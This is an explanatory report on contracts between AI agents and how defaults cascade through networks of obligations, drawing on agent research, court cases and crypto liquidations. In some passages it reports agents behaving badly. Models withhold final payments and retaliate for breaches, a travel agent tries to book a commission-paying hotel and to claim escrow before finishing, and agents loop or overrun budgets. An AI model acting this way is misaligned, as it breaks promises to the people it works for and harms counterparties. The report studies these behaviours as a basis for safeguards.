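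Andersson and Sandholm (1998), in *Leveled commitment contracting among myopic individually rational agents*, compared rules for exit penalties in simulations with myopic agents, which took any immediate gain without looking further ahead. Penalties that rose with a global clock prevented infinite loops, but a local clock could not guarantee this. Contracts with exit penalties produced significantly better results overall than binding contracts of the same type.

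Their follow-up, *Leveled commitment contracts with myopic and strategic agents* (2000), added agents that looked ahead and agents that tried to maximise everyone's total benefit. Low but nonzero penalties worked best in every setting, which is good evidence against both completely binding contracts and completely free exit in those simulated markets. But the study measured success by the agents' total benefit, which can rise even if a firm in B's position loses heavily. The agents were also simple programs, and language models might loop more or less often.

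### Changing a contract without losing part of it

Often no party wants to leave the contract, but its terms no longer suit the circumstances. *Collaboration Contracts for Cross-Organizational Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a buyer who orders 90 units from a supplier. A carrier will deliver the units, and the buyer will pay after accepting them. Then a road closes and the units can't arrive on time.

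The carrier's agent proposes a later delivery date. The proposal doesn't mention payment, which is understandable because nobody owes money yet. But the buyer has already promised to pay the supplier once the goods are accepted, C(buyer, supplier, *goods accepted*, *payment made*), even though nothing has triggered that promise. If the parties replace the old contract with one that covers only delivery, the supplier can't be sure that the buyer still has to pay. The parties might also disagree about whether the date has changed, with the carrier working to the new date while the buyer counts every day after the old one as late.

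Wang and colleagues' remedy starts from a ledger of every promise that is still open, including those that nothing has triggered. An amendment must deal with each promise in the ledger, whether or not the person or agent proposing the change remembered it. There are five options: carry the promise over unchanged, record it as fulfilled, excuse it under a clause in the contract, record it as broken, or have someone with the authority to do so waive it. If a promise changes in substance, the parties must end the old one on valid grounds and separately agree to a new one. For the road closure, the result might be:

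| Promise | How the amendment could deal with it |
|---|---|
| The supplier delivers by the old date | End it and create a promise with a later date |
| The carrier transports the goods by the old date | End it and create a promise with a later date |
| The buyer pays after accepting the goods | Carry it over unchanged |
| The buyer pays extra for faster transport | Create it as a new promise, if the buyer agrees |

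Every affected firm must then confirm exactly the same text. If anyone alters a term, earlier confirmations no longer count. Silence doesn't count as consent, and neither does an agent's claim that its firm has approved. Once all the firms have confirmed, the software replaces the whole contract in one step. Until then, the old version stays in force, so the parties are never left with half an amendment.

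### Did the rule help?

Wang and colleagues tested their rules with a Qwen language model in simulated trade. They ran each case twice, once with all the rules and once with one rule removed (several in the last row below). A run counted as correct if the ledger ended in the right state, with every obligation treated correctly. Half the cases were ordinary, and half contained a trap, such as an amendment that left out an obligation. Each figure below is out of 50.

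| Rule removed | Hard cases correct, with and without the rule | Ordinary cases correct, with and without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The ledger decides what an amendment must cover | 37 and 16 | 30 and 30 |
| Untriggered promises count as open | 1 and 10 | 29 and 21 |
| Old promises end and new ones begin in one step | 0 and 0 | 31 and 35 |
| All affected parties sign before the contract closes | 31 and 37 | 30 and 30 |
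| Several of these protections together | 30 and 41 | 31 and 35 |

The first row is the paper's clearest success. Under the rule that the ledger determines what an amendment must cover, 74% of the hard cases ended correctly, compared with 32% when the proposal could determine it. Blocking bad amendments at the end doesn't explain the whole gain. In 17 of the 24 pairs where only the run with the rule succeeded, the other run had gone wrong earlier, by getting stuck in a loop or stopping too soon, so the software's feedback may also have helped the agents.

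The second row is closest to the problem of the forgotten payment, and its results on hard cases were worse with the rule than without it. The records aren't detailed enough to show whether the rule blocked lawful amendments or its absence allowed unsafe shortcuts. A later check of 40 runs couldn't settle this because every run failed, with or without the rule. The agents had requested confirmation of the new freight fee in the buyer's name, although most of their proposals made the fee payable to the carrier. The software rejected the mismatch, and because it issued each confirmation only once, the agents couldn't correct it.

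No other difference in the table passed the paper's statistical test. In the third row, no hard case succeeded either way, so the results provide no evidence about that rule. Wang and colleagues also compared their software with a version that had similar functions in separate modules. Their software got 53 of 477 cases right, and the alternative got 54. Neither version completed any amendments, and in over 90% of the runs the agents never attempted the step the case was designed to test.

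Three agents completed the whole process once, in a later version. After 20 of 75 units had arrived late, the supplier's capacity fell and the road closed. The agents agreed on a new route, new deadlines and an extra freight fee, and the buyer waived the earlier delay. The amended contract counted the 20 units towards the total, and the other 55 arrived on time. The developers stopped after this success, so it shows that the process can work but not how often.

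An amendment can also affect people who haven't signed the contract, such as a customer waiting for the buyer's finished goods. In a separate simulation, software traced the effects of 500 changes to a network of linked contracts. It flagged everything that was affected, but only 39% of what it flagged was actually affected. Tracing still took 28% less work than rechecking everything. However, the software had all the links from the start, while independent firms would often have to discover them.

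### When the parties disagree about what is owed

Two honest firms can also disagree about which promises exist because their messages cross. *Multiagent Commitment Alignment* (Chopra and Singh, 2009) gives the example of a bookseller, Bookie, who promises Alice a book if she pays $12. Bookie changes his mind and sends a cancellation, but Alice sends the money before it arrives.

Alice thinks her payment triggered the promise, so Bookie owes her the book. Bookie thinks her payment came after he had cancelled. Whether he has broken his promise depends on which came first, but the order depends on whose messages we look at.

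The parties are "aligned", in Chopra and Singh's sense, if the debtor recognises every commitment that the creditor believes it is owed. They propose five rules that keep parties aligned even when messages cross:

- Repeating an old offer doesn't revive it. If Alice's rejection crosses a second copy of Bookie's offer, both treat the offer as dead. To make the same offer again, Bookie must give it a new reference number.
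- Cancelling or rejecting a promise also removes any weaker version of it. If Alice rejects two books for $12, she also rejects one book for $12.
- If a rejection arrives before the offer it refers to, the offer has no effect when it arrives.
- A creditor who learns that the condition has come true must tell the debtor, and a debtor who fulfils the promise must tell the creditor.
- The parties agree in advance whether a cancellation or a trigger wins if the two cross.

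Chopra and Singh see no general reason to favour either the trigger or the cancellation under the last rule. If the trigger takes priority, Bookie must confirm that he owes the book once he learns about the payment. If the cancellation takes priority, Alice must release him. Their agreement wouldn't make that second outcome fair, because Alice would also want her $12 back, and a refund would need a separate promise.

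The parties could avoid crossed messages by requiring an acknowledgement before any cancellation takes effect. Chopra and Singh reject this because a debtor would then need the creditor's approval to cancel. Wang and colleagues require approval for amendments, but these change what both sides owe, so waiting for consent makes more sense.

The rules assume that both parties understand each message in the same way. They wouldn't have helped with the earlier coffee order, where both agents agreed on "18" but one meant bags and the other meant crates. They also don't undo anything a party did while mistaken. Suppose the parts maker cancels its promise to ship just as the assembler's agent learns that somebody has booked a carrier. The agent believes the parts are coming and promises lamps to the retailer. If the cancellation takes precedence, the assembler and the parts maker will soon agree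 that no parts are due, but the assembler will still owe the retailer the lamps.

### Cancelling for a mistake

On 19 April 2017, the trading firm B2C2 sold the cryptocurrency ether for about 10 bitcoin per unit, roughly 250 times the market price of about 0.04 bitcoin. The buyers were customers of an exchange in Singapore run by the company Quoine, and no person had approved the trades.

Quoine had failed to update part of its system, so most of the usual offers disappeared from the exchange. Its software wrongly classified some customers who had borrowed to trade as short of collateral, and bought ether on their behalf at whatever price was available. B2C2's program was still offering to sell, and its programmer had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for times when it had too few offers to calculate a normal one.

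Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine's terms described completed trades as irreversible, and in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal held that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2. Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had made a mistake that B2C2 knew or should have known about. A program can't know anything in the legal sense, so the court asked what B2C2's programmer had known or believed up to the time of the trades. It found that he had chosen the fallback price to protect B2C2, not to exploit somebody else's error.

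The majority also held that the buyers were mistaken about whether the exchange would work properly, not about a term of the contract such as the price. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented and would have allowed the reversal, because any reasonable trader who learned what had happened would have recognised a fundamental error at once.

The majority's test suits programs that do exactly what someone wrote, but it is harder to apply to an agent built on a language model, which might choose a price that no programmer considered. Article 8 of the UN model law described earlier avoids this difficulty in countries that adopt it, because its test is what the other party knew or should have known.

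The error rule in section 10 of the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act mainly protects people. An individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can avoid the result if the agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. They must report the error promptly, take reasonable steps to return what they received, and not have used it or benefited from it, so someone who has already resold the goods loses this protection.

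That rule protects individuals, so it does not apply when two agents deal with each other. If the parties agreed on a procedure for detecting errors in their messages and only one followed it, that party can avoid the effect of an error the other would have caught by following it. Otherwise, the outcome depends on the contract and the ordinary law of mistake.

Canceling a contract because of a mistake undoes only that contract. Suppose the assembler's agent orders 20,000 sets of parts instead of 200, and the parts maker's agent immediately buys enough copper to make them. If the assembler later cancels its order because of the error, the parts maker loses its customer but still owes the metal supplier, which made no mistake, for the copper. The parts maker can't easily claim that its copper order was also a mistake, because it meant to buy that amount and was wrong only about its reason for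 buying.

The parts maker could have made its copper order conditional on the assembler's order still standing a day later, but this would have passed the risk on to the metal supplier. It would be better to catch the error before anyone relied on it. The assembler and the parts maker could agree, for example, that any order more than ten times the usual size needs a second confirmation from a person. The parts maker's agent would wait for that confirmation before buying copper.

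## Would contracts that agents cannot break prevent cascades?

A second confirmation protects the parts maker only if its agent waits for it. Software could enforce the wait by blocking any action the contract doesn't allow, and two proposals from 2026 apply this idea to AI agents. If it worked, no agent could break a promise just because doing so was profitable, which would remove one cause of cascades. But crypto lending services already enforce their contracts automatically, and losses still spread there.

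### A proof before every action

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, propose writing an agent's contract in a formal language and making the agent prove, before each action, that the action keeps to it. In their main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The terms are:

- **Budget.** The agency's agent may commit at most €2,000, including fees.
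- **Passport.** It may send the family's passport only to the consulate.
- **Hotels.** It may book only hotels with a rating of at least 7 out of 10, given by an AI model that both sides choose when they sign.
- **Goal.** The job is done when the agent has confirmed bookings for all three nights and the consulate has granted the visa.
- **Payment.** A separate €300 sits in escrow from the start. The agency gets it when its agent proves that it has reached the goal. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets it back.

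A program that both sides trust checks each proof and allows the action only if the proof is correct. In the paper's sample session, the agency's agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating, so no valid proof exists and the booking fails. The hotel is then rated 5, which rules it out. The agent books another hotel, rated 8, for €900. It later tries to claim the €300 while the visa is still pending, and the program blocks that too. Once the visa arrives, the agency gets its money without needing the family's approval.

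The proof has to cover everything that could happen, including anything that depends on facts the agent can't see. After the €900 booking, €1,100 of the budget remains. If another booking would probably cost €1,000 but could reach €1,150 with fees, the agent can't make it. Writing $K(s)$ for "every clause holds in situation *s*", an agent that sees *v* may take action *a* only if

$$\forall s, s':\quad \big(\text{View}(s)=v \;\land\; K(s) \;\land\; D_a(s,s')\big) \;\Rightarrow\; K(s')$$

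Here *s* is any situation that would look like *v* to the agent, and $D_a(s,s')$ means that the action could lead from *s* to *s′*, according to a model of the booking service that comes with the contract. (The model must also cover the action in the first place.)

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold at every moment from the start of the contract to its end, even if the agent is hostile. They also prove that the escrow pays out only if the agent has reached the goal, and that a contract with a deadline starts to pay out or wind down by then. The proofs rest on assumptions about everything except the agent's honesty:

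- The checking program accepts only correct proofs, and the surrounding software runs as specified.
- The models include everything that an action or the outside world could change.
- The contract starts with every clause satisfied, and the software can keep it that way between the agent's actions.
- The records match the world.
- The clauses capture what the parties want to protect.
- The agent has no other way to act.

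A hotel that charges more than its agreed maximum would violate these assumptions. The theorems also do not guarantee that anyone does the job. If the agency's agent never finds a suitable hotel, the family gets its €300 back but does not get a holiday. The paper also leaves open how often agents could find the proofs in time, and how much computation this would take. It covers one agent under one contract and leaves shared resources and subcontracts to a second paper, so it proves nothing about a chain of contracts.

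### Budgets that pass down a chain

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) addresses chains, but its contracts limit what agents use rather than proving that each action is safe. The paper opens with a four-agent research system from late 2025 in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, which cost $47,000.

Their contracts list an agent's inputs, outputs and permitted skills, along with a budget for each resource, a time limit, success criteria and conditions for termination. Each success criterion has a weight, and the agent fulfils the contract once the weights of the criteria it has met add up to an agreed total. If it uses up any budget before then, the software stops it.

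An agent may hire others under similar contracts, but the budgets it hands out can't add up to more than its own. An agent with 100,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that language models process) might keep 10,000 in reserve and divide the other 90,000 among three helpers, who could divide their shares again. Unused tokens return to the pool. Applying the same rule to stock would have stopped the parts maker's three sales agents from promising 180 switches when the company had 100.

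Ye and Tan tested these contracts in four experiments. In the first, one agent wrote code for 70 problems and another reviewed it. The contract limited the pair to 50,000 tokens and three rounds per problem, while without it they had six rounds and no token limit. Contracts cut average use from 34,606 tokens to 3,461, but the agents solved 37 problems instead of 42. That difference could be due to chance, or the contracts could have made the agents less successful. The reported variance implies that the pair never reached 50,000 tokens under contract, so the reduction in token use must have come from the limit on rounds or from telling the agents about their budgets.

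The second experiment had teams of three agents research 50 topics. The budgets they handed down never exceeded the total, but one agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software stopped it. Such overruns are possible because the software can count the tokens used by a request to the model only after the request has finished.

In the third experiment, agents wrote messages for 24 crises. Agents with contracts used 23% fewer tokens with no detectable loss of quality, and one agent without a contract got stuck evaluating its work and never submitted anything. The last experiment, with 50 logic puzzles, shows that tight limits can reduce accuracy. Agents solved 86% of the puzzles with 90 seconds and moderate reasoning, but 70% with 30 seconds and no extended reasoning.

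Whether a budget could prevent a cascade depends on what it counts. A budget that counts only money already spent would miss a promise to pay next month. The travel contract counts money as soon as the agent commits it, which is safer.

### What strict enforcement would prevent

In the catering experiment described earlier, models often withheld the last payment once they had all the food. Holding that payment in escrow would have prevented this. Models also answered most breaches with a breach of their own, so preventing the first breach would prevent the retaliation.

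Escrow also protects a creditor from a debtor's bad luck. In the earlier example, B defaulted only because A couldn't pay it in full. If A had put the 100 it owed in escrow beforehand, B could have paid C.

Requiring agents to put money aside in advance might even reduce panic. The banks in Caballero and Simsek's ring hoarded cash because they couldn't tell whether their debtors were exposed to the failing bank. A firm whose customers have already put the money aside has less reason to worry about who owes money to those customers.

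### When every contract is kept and somebody still loses

Two enforced contracts can conflict. Suppose the assembler's lender requires it to keep at least $500 in the bank, and the assembler's order for switches lapses unless it pays $300 by Friday. The assembler has $700, so paying would leave only $400. The software blocks the payment and the order lapses. Both contracts worked as written, but the assembler has no switches and the retailer gets no lamps.

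Actions that are proved safe separately can also be unsafe together. If two agents share an account with $1,000 in it, each can prove that spending $700 won't overdraw the account. If both then spend the money, the account is $400 short. Ciliberto and colleagues' rules for combining separately proved components require that neither component affects the other in ways the proofs left out. But somebody has to check this for each combination, which is hard when independent firms hold the contracts.

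Escrow requires cash that firms may not have. Before A's loss, A, B and C could settle debts of 250 with only 65 of their own cash. If each had to fund its debts in advance, together they would need all 250 at once. Firms that need incoming payments to fund their own escrow could also end up waiting for one another. One reason full prefunding would prevent defaults is therefore that some trades would not take place.

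Breaking a contract can also limit the damage. Suppose the assembler has $600 and owes a lender $500 today. It also needs $400 for wages to finish an order. The order will bring in $1,000 next week, when the assembler must also pay a supplier $600.

| | Software pays the lender today | The lender waits a week |
|---|---|---|
| Lender receives | $500 | $500, a week late |
| Order | Unfinished | Finished |
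| Supplier receives | $100 of $600 | $600 |
| Assembler is left with | Nothing | $100 |

A lender that understood the situation might agree to wait, or the contract could let the assembler pay a set fee for extra time, much like an exit penalty. But if software takes the money the moment it falls due, the assembler has no time to ask for an extension.

### Loans that enforce themselves

Crypto lending is the closest existing test of strict enforcement. Its borrowers are mostly people and firms, and the programs that enforce the loans generally follow fixed rules, so it provides evidence about automatic contracts rather than AI agents.

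Suppose a borrower deposits 10 tokens worth $100 each and borrows $780. The loan must stay below 80% of the value of the deposit. The price then falls to $97, so the deposit is worth $970 and the limit is $776. What follows is a liquidation:

1. A price feed reports the fall to the lending contract, which now allows anyone to repay the loan.
2. A trading program repays the $780.
3. The contract gives the program tokens worth $780 plus a bonus of, say, 7%. That comes to about 8.6 of the 10 tokens, and the borrower keeps the rest.
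4. If the program borrowed the $780 for this purpose, it sells the tokens at once to pay the money back.

Lehar and Parlour (2022), in *Systemic fragility in decentralised markets*, found that such sales lower the token's price, and that some of the fall is permanent. Lehar and Parlour also describe how lower prices spread to other exchanges, reach the price feeds and trigger more liquidations. Suppose there are three such loans, each secured by 10 tokens, and each forced sale lowers the price by $3:

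| Loan | Liquidation starts below | Price at liquidation | Price after the sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| $780 | $97.50 | $97 | $94 |
| $760 | $95.00 | $94 | $91 |
| $740 | $92.50 | $91 | $88 |

Without the forced sales, the price would have stayed at $97 and the second and third borrowers would have kept their tokens. Nobody missed a payment, and the lenders got all their money back. The borrowers, and anyone else who owned the token, bore the losses.

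### October 2025

On 10 October 2025, President Trump announced new tariffs on Chinese imports, and crypto prices fell sharply. *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026) reports that more than $19 billion of positions were forcibly closed over the next 24 hours. Most of these positions were bets made with borrowed money. An exchange closes such a bet when the trader's deposit no longer covers the losses.

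Aave, the largest crypto lending service, lost little. The risk firm Chaos Labs (2025) counted about $180 million of liquidations there and about $500,000 in bad debt, or 0.3% of that amount. Aave made about $1.5 million. The liquidations generated about $10 million in bonuses, which came out of the borrowers' collateral. One borrower wrote on Aave's forum about losing almost 17,000 tokens to clear a debt of about $157,000. The borrower said the tokens normally sold for over $17 each, which would make them worth about $290,000.

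To find out how far forced sales caused more forced sales, Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, studied one exchange, Hyperliquid, where every forced trade is public. The measure is the amount of further forced selling that each dollar of forced selling triggers:

$$\lambda = k\,\tilde\rho$$

Here *k* is the fractional change in price caused by a dollar of selling, and $\tilde\rho$ is the dollars of forced sales a price move triggers, divided by the fractional size of the move. If λ is below 1, each round of sales is smaller than the last, and a dollar of initial sales leads to $1/(1-\lambda)$ dollars of sales in total. In the example with three loans, each sale triggered another of about the same size until no loans were left, so λ was about 1.

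On Hyperliquid, λ peaked at about 0.2, which would turn $1 of forced sales into $1.25. About 88% of the forced selling after the crash began came within 30 minutes. The tariff news and the large number of exposed traders therefore explain most of the damage on that exchange, and the chain reaction added little.

This result may not generalise, for two reasons. Hyperliquid has a backstop fund that takes over failing positions without selling them on the open market. The fund absorbed 63% of the forced sales, including $576 million of the $641 million in the worst minute. Garcia Seuma expects λ to be higher on exchanges without such a fund, but hasn't tested this. The study also couldn't measure how sales on one exchange caused sales on another, although the exchanges trade the same assets.

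### When the software enforces a mistake

A perfectly enforceable contract can still have the wrong terms. Ciliberto and colleagues imagine a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates. They suggest that another agent could search for absurd outcomes the clauses allow and show them to the parties before they sign.

Aave's borrowers met a costlier version of this problem on 10 March 2026, when a new automated program for keeping price limits up to date made its first update. The program set a new date but could not raise the exchange rate enough to match it, because a safety rule limited the increase. This undervalued one kind of collateral by about 2.85% and triggered roughly $26.6 million of liquidations, according to LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem* (2026). LlamaRisk, which advises Aave on risk, argues that a simulation beforehand would have caught the error.

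The lending contracts did what their code required, but 34 accounts lost collateral they should have kept. *wstETH CAPO Oracle Incident User Reimbursement* (TokenLogic, 2026) proposed refunding the owners about 512 ether. A refund was practical because Aave had a treasury and a public record of every account. Independent firms whose agents had acted on a wrong price might have neither.

### Collateral, exposure limits and clearing houses

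Banks and exchanges have older ways to keep one default from causing others, and firms could apply them to agents' contracts.

**Collateral** protects a creditor without requiring the debtor to set aside the full payment in cash, but only while the collateral keeps its value. In April 2026, a theft from another crypto service, Kelp, cast doubt on the backing of a token that Aave accepted as collateral. Aave's estimated bad debt from the theft was $124 million to $230 million, hundreds of times its bad debt from the October crash (Russo, *Aave Models $124M to $230M in Bad Debt From Kelp Exploit*). Aave's deposits fell by about $6 billion within a day, according to The Defiant (2026). A comment on Aave's *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* (2026) points out that each withdrawal gave the remaining lenders more reason to leave, because it increased their share of the loss, and that users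 with bots could get out first.

**Exposure limits** cap how much any one party may owe a firm. In Jackson and Pernoud's example, each bank could afford to lose 2 but had lent 2.5 to each of four others, so one default could make it insolvent. With a limit of 2 per borrower, it would have survived that default. Limits tie up no cash, though firms have to turn down some business. They also suit proof-carrying contracts, since "no customer ever owes us more than $2,000" is a clause that must hold at every moment. But they don't help if several debtors fail together, or if debtors that look independent have the same owner.

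A **clearing house** stands between the parties, so each member either owes it money or is owed money by it. In the example of A, B and C, A owes 100 and is owed 60, so it pays the clearing house 40. The clearing house then pays 10 to B and 30 to C, and A's payment of 40 has settled debts of 250. If A loses its 50 and can't pay, the clearing house still owes B and C their money. It therefore collects a deposit, called margin, from every member, and usually keeps a shared fund for larger losses.

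Crypto exchanges work in a similar way. *Autodeleveraging* (2025) describes how several exchanges responded in October 2025 when the shared fund ran out. They turned to auto-deleveraging, which means closing profitable positions by force because the losing side can't pay. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) reports $2.05 billion of such closures on Hyperliquid on one day that month. The law firm Seward & Kissel warns that this can spread losses to careful traders. For example, a trader who owns a token and has an equal bet against it is safe whichever way the price moves. If the exchange closes the bet, the next fall in price could force the trader to sell the token as well.

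Margin can also drain a healthy firm's cash. Suppose the parts maker owns copper worth $1,000 and, to protect itself against a fall in price, has a contract that gains whatever the copper loses. It has paid a deposit of 10%, or $100. Copper then rises by 10%, and the clearing house responds to the unsettled market by raising deposits to 20%:

| | Cash due today |
|---|---|
| Loss on the contract | $100 |
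| Increase in the deposit, from $100 to 20% of $1,100 | $120 |
| Total margin call | $220 |

The parts maker is no poorer, because its copper has gained $100 in value, but it gets that money only when it sells the copper. If it has $150 in cash, it must borrow, sell copper or leave another bill unpaid. An agent that pays from a fixed wallet could miss the call within minutes.

When many firms sell assets at once to meet such calls, the sales make the problem worse. In *A Repo Model of Fire Sales with VWAP and LOB Pricing Mechanisms* (2020), banks borrow against their assets, and the amount they can borrow depends on how much all the banks are selling. The model always has a mildest and a most severe outcome, which can differ unless further conditions hold. Similarly, in September 2022, British pension funds sold government bonds to meet collateral calls, which lowered bond prices and led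 to more calls, until the Bank of England stepped in to buy.

A clearing house can reduce the danger by collecting larger deposits in calm periods, so that it needs to ask for less in a crisis. Its members would then have that cash tied up all the time.

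## How is a failed network of obligations unwound?

Collateral and exposure limits make cascades less likely, but some networks will still fail. Someone must then unwind them by ending, reversing or settling the linked contracts. For debts, the simplest step is netting, in which the parties cancel offsetting debts and pay only the differences.

### Cancelling debts all round

In the earlier ring, A owes B 100, B owes C 90 and C owes A 60. If they cancel 60 from each debt, A owes B 40, B owes C 30 and C owes nothing. Nobody's net position changes. Suppose A then loses its 50, and defaulters lose half of what they have, as before.

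| | No netting | Cancel 60 all round | New debts: A owes B 10 and C 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who defaults | A, B and C | A and B | A |
| B is left with | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| C is left with | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Lost to the costs of default | 15 | 5 | 0 |

After simple cancellation, C can't default because it owes nothing. In the last column, new debts replace all the old ones, so that no firm both owes money and is owed it. This saves B from default too. But C does worse than in the middle column, because it has swapped a claim on B, which had 10 of its own, for a claim on A, which has nothing.

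C might therefore refuse, which it would be free to do. European merchants have netted debts since the thirteenth century, and banks now use specialised firms to do it. *Post-trade netting and contagion* (Veraart and Zhang, 2025) describes how banks send such a firm their lists of contracts and the changes they would tolerate. The firm then calculates a new set of contracts, which takes effect only if every participant agrees. This is called portfolio compression when the aim is to shrink the total of outstanding contracts.

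Veraart and Zhang prove that if every party takes part and the netting makes total debt as small as possible, contagion through those debts disappears. The only parties that still default, like A in the last column, are those that would have defaulted even if everyone else had paid in full.

Netting can cause a default that would not otherwise have happened if some parties stay outside it. Suppose X owes Y and Z 50 each, and Y owes X 50. X and Y each have 20 of their own, while Z has nothing of its own and owes its landlord 30. Suppose also that default itself adds no costs.

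| | No netting | X and Y cancel 50 |
|---|---|---|
| X can pay out | 70 | 20 |
| Z receives from X | 35 | 20 |
| Z pays its landlord (owes 30) | 30 | 20 |
| Y is left with | 5 | 20 |

X defaults with or without netting. Without netting, Y and Z share X's 70 equally. Netting in effect pays Y in full and leaves Z with whatever remains, so Z defaults too. The World Federation of Exchanges' *Clearing financial networks* likewise warns that customers outside a netting arrangement end up ranking behind those inside it.

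Y would still welcome the deal. Schuldenzucker, Seuken and Battiston (2018), in *Portfolio Compression*, give an example in which every participating bank prefers compression although it makes the system as a whole worse off. In their simulations, compression made networks more resilient to small shocks but more vulnerable to large ones. The example of X, Y and Z suggests one reason, since Y could absorb 15 of X's shortfall without failing and netting removed that cushion.

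Veraart and Zhang prove that, in the best outcome the clearing rule allows, netting can't cause new defaults if all the participants would have survived without it. Netting is therefore safest among sound firms, though nobody knows in advance which firms will stay sound. Choosing the best debts to cancel is also hard. In *Optimal Portfolio Compression for Priority-Proportional Clearing with Defaulting Costs*, Csáji, Mateiu and colleagues (2026) prove that deciding whether any netting could save a particular bank is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems described earlier, even for plain debts with no default costs. They also give a method that finds the best netting with standard optimisation software and may be fast enough for many real networks.

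Agents could look every day for debts to cancel against each other, but only among sums that their principals definitely owe. The retailer's promise to pay if the lamps arrive is not yet a debt, so cancelling it against a debt would mean guessing whether the lamps will arrive.

### One calculation for a whole market

Souk al-Manakh was a speculative stock market that grew up alongside Kuwait's official one in 1980 and 1981. One trader's default brought it down in 1982. The crash left debts of $94 billion, more than four times Kuwait's annual output, according to Elimam, Girgis and Kotob (1996), in *The use of linear programming in disentangling the bankruptcies*. The legal cases arose from 29,000 postdated cheques, which holders could cash only from a later date. If these made up all the debt, the average cheque was for about $3.2 million.

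The courts could not settle the traders' debts one at a time because, as with A, B and C, what each could pay depended on what the others paid. Elimam, Girgis and Kotob instead used linear programming, a standard method for finding the largest or smallest value of a quantity within a set of limits. For A, B and C, after A loses its 50 but without default costs, a simple version would be:

$$
\begin{aligned}
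\text{maximise}\quad & p_A+p_B+p_C\\
\text{subject to}\quad & p_A\le 100,\quad p_A\le p_C\\
& p_B\le 90,\quad p_B\le 10+p_A\\
& p_C\le 60,\quad p_C\le 5+p_B
\end{aligned}
$$

The limits come from Eisenberg and Noe's rule, and the clearing payments are again 60, 70 and 60. A and B are insolvent and pay 60% and 78% of their debts, while C pays in full.

The Kuwaiti models did this for the whole market. They identified the insolvent traders and calculated what fraction of their debts each could pay. They also divided each insolvent trader's assets among the creditors by type, because the traders held other assets besides cash. Elimam, Girgis and Kotob (1997) report in *A Solution to Post Crash Debt Entanglements in Kuwait's al-Manakh Stock Market* that the models formed the basis of the final court decisions, and estimate that this avoided more than $10 billion in legal costs. Resolving the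 crisis still took about four years, partly because of legal and financial disputes that the models could not settle.

The method worked because the debts were fixed sums that somebody had written down. With contracts like the credit default swaps described earlier, the calculation might have had several answers or none.

### When nobody can reconstruct the claims

Lloyd's reinsurers, who had reinsured one another in a circle, had no such list. This spiral led to a dispute, lasting until 2009, over losses from the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in 1989 and the Iraqi invasion of Kuwait in 1990.

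Iraqi forces seized 15 Kuwait Airways aircraft, and bombing later damaged a British Airways aircraft left at the airport. Insurers treated these losses as one event and passed claims round the spiral for about five years. In 2003, the English Court of Appeal held that there had been two events. The number of events affects what a reinsurer pays, because excess-of-loss cover starts above a threshold for each event. If the threshold is 10, two losses of 8 from one event total 16 and the reinsurer pays 6, but it pays nothing if they come from separate events. In 2005, the court also held that Exxon's insurance did not cover the cost of cleaning up the oil, although that cost was part of the claims already in circulation.

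Insurers therefore had to remove the wrong amounts, but each correction could change whether the next contract had reached its threshold, and so on around the spiral. Payments across the market stopped, and *Unravelling the Spiral* (McQuillian and Wilks, 2009) puts the number of disputed claims at more than 4,000. Some firms had already ended their contracts through private settlements, which the judge called "roadblocks". Those settlements might or might not have allowed for the errors.

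Equitas, which had taken over the rights of the Lloyd's syndicates, sued the reinsurer R&Q over 26 contracts as a test case. Nobody could reconstruct the spiral. R&Q argued that Equitas should receive nothing unless it proved each claim, contract by contract. Equitas offered actuarial models that simulated how the losses would have passed through typical reinsurance contracts.

The judge accepted the models. According to Pinsent Masons' *Equitas Limited v R&Q Reinsurance Company (UK) Limited*, he reasoned that Equitas only had to show that its claims were more likely than not to be valid, and could use whatever evidence it had. He used the more cautious of two modelled scenarios and found that 86.5% of the syndicates' losses from Kuwait and 75% of those from the *Exxon Valdez* were recoverable. He called the technique expensive and imperfect, but thought it much better than leaving the losses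 "to lie crudely where they fall".

The models represented typical reinsurers, so they could misjudge a firm with unusual contracts. Court rulings exposed these errors more than a decade after the losses. Agents' logs might make such models unnecessary, but only if firms kept the logs for long enough.

### Nine hundred thousand trades

Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, was a party to more than 900,000 derivatives trades when it filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. Fleming and Sarkar, in *The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers*, describe a special trading session the day before the filing, in which market participants tried to net offsetting positions. Hardly anyone traded, and the attempt largely failed.

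US bankruptcy law normally stops creditors from seizing a bankrupt company's assets or pressing their claims individually. Most derivatives are exempt, so Lehman's trading partners could end their contracts immediately. Lehman's parent company had guaranteed nearly all of its subsidiaries' derivatives, so its bankruptcy put those contracts in default too, even though the largest derivatives subsidiary did not file for bankruptcy until October.

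By mid-November, 733,000 trades had ended, but the parties still had to agree on which trades they had made, what each was worth and who owed the difference. The table shows their progress on Lehman's roughly 6,000 derivatives contracts, many of which covered a large number of trades.

| | Both sides' records reconciled | Valued | Finally settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2009 | 45% | 35% | 6% |
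| November 2009 | 61% | 50% | 17% |
| September 2010 | 95% | 87% | 46% |
| March 2011 | 99% | 99% | 59% |
| December 2012 | not reported | not reported | 84% |

By March 2011, Lehman and its counterparties had valued almost every contract but settled only 59%, so finding the records was no longer the main obstacle. Each side could choose a valuation that suited it. By Lehman's account, the Japanese bank Nomura appeared to owe it $484 million shortly before their contracts ended. Nomura later changed its valuation method and claimed that Lehman owed it $217 million.

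Trading partners also chose which contracts to end. Those that stood to receive money usually terminated, while those that would have owed money often kept their contracts open and stopped paying. Some lost out because contracts with an automatic termination clause counted as having ended on the previous Friday, although Lehman filed at about one o'clock on a Monday morning. Their holders had been without protection over the weekend and had no chance to replace it.

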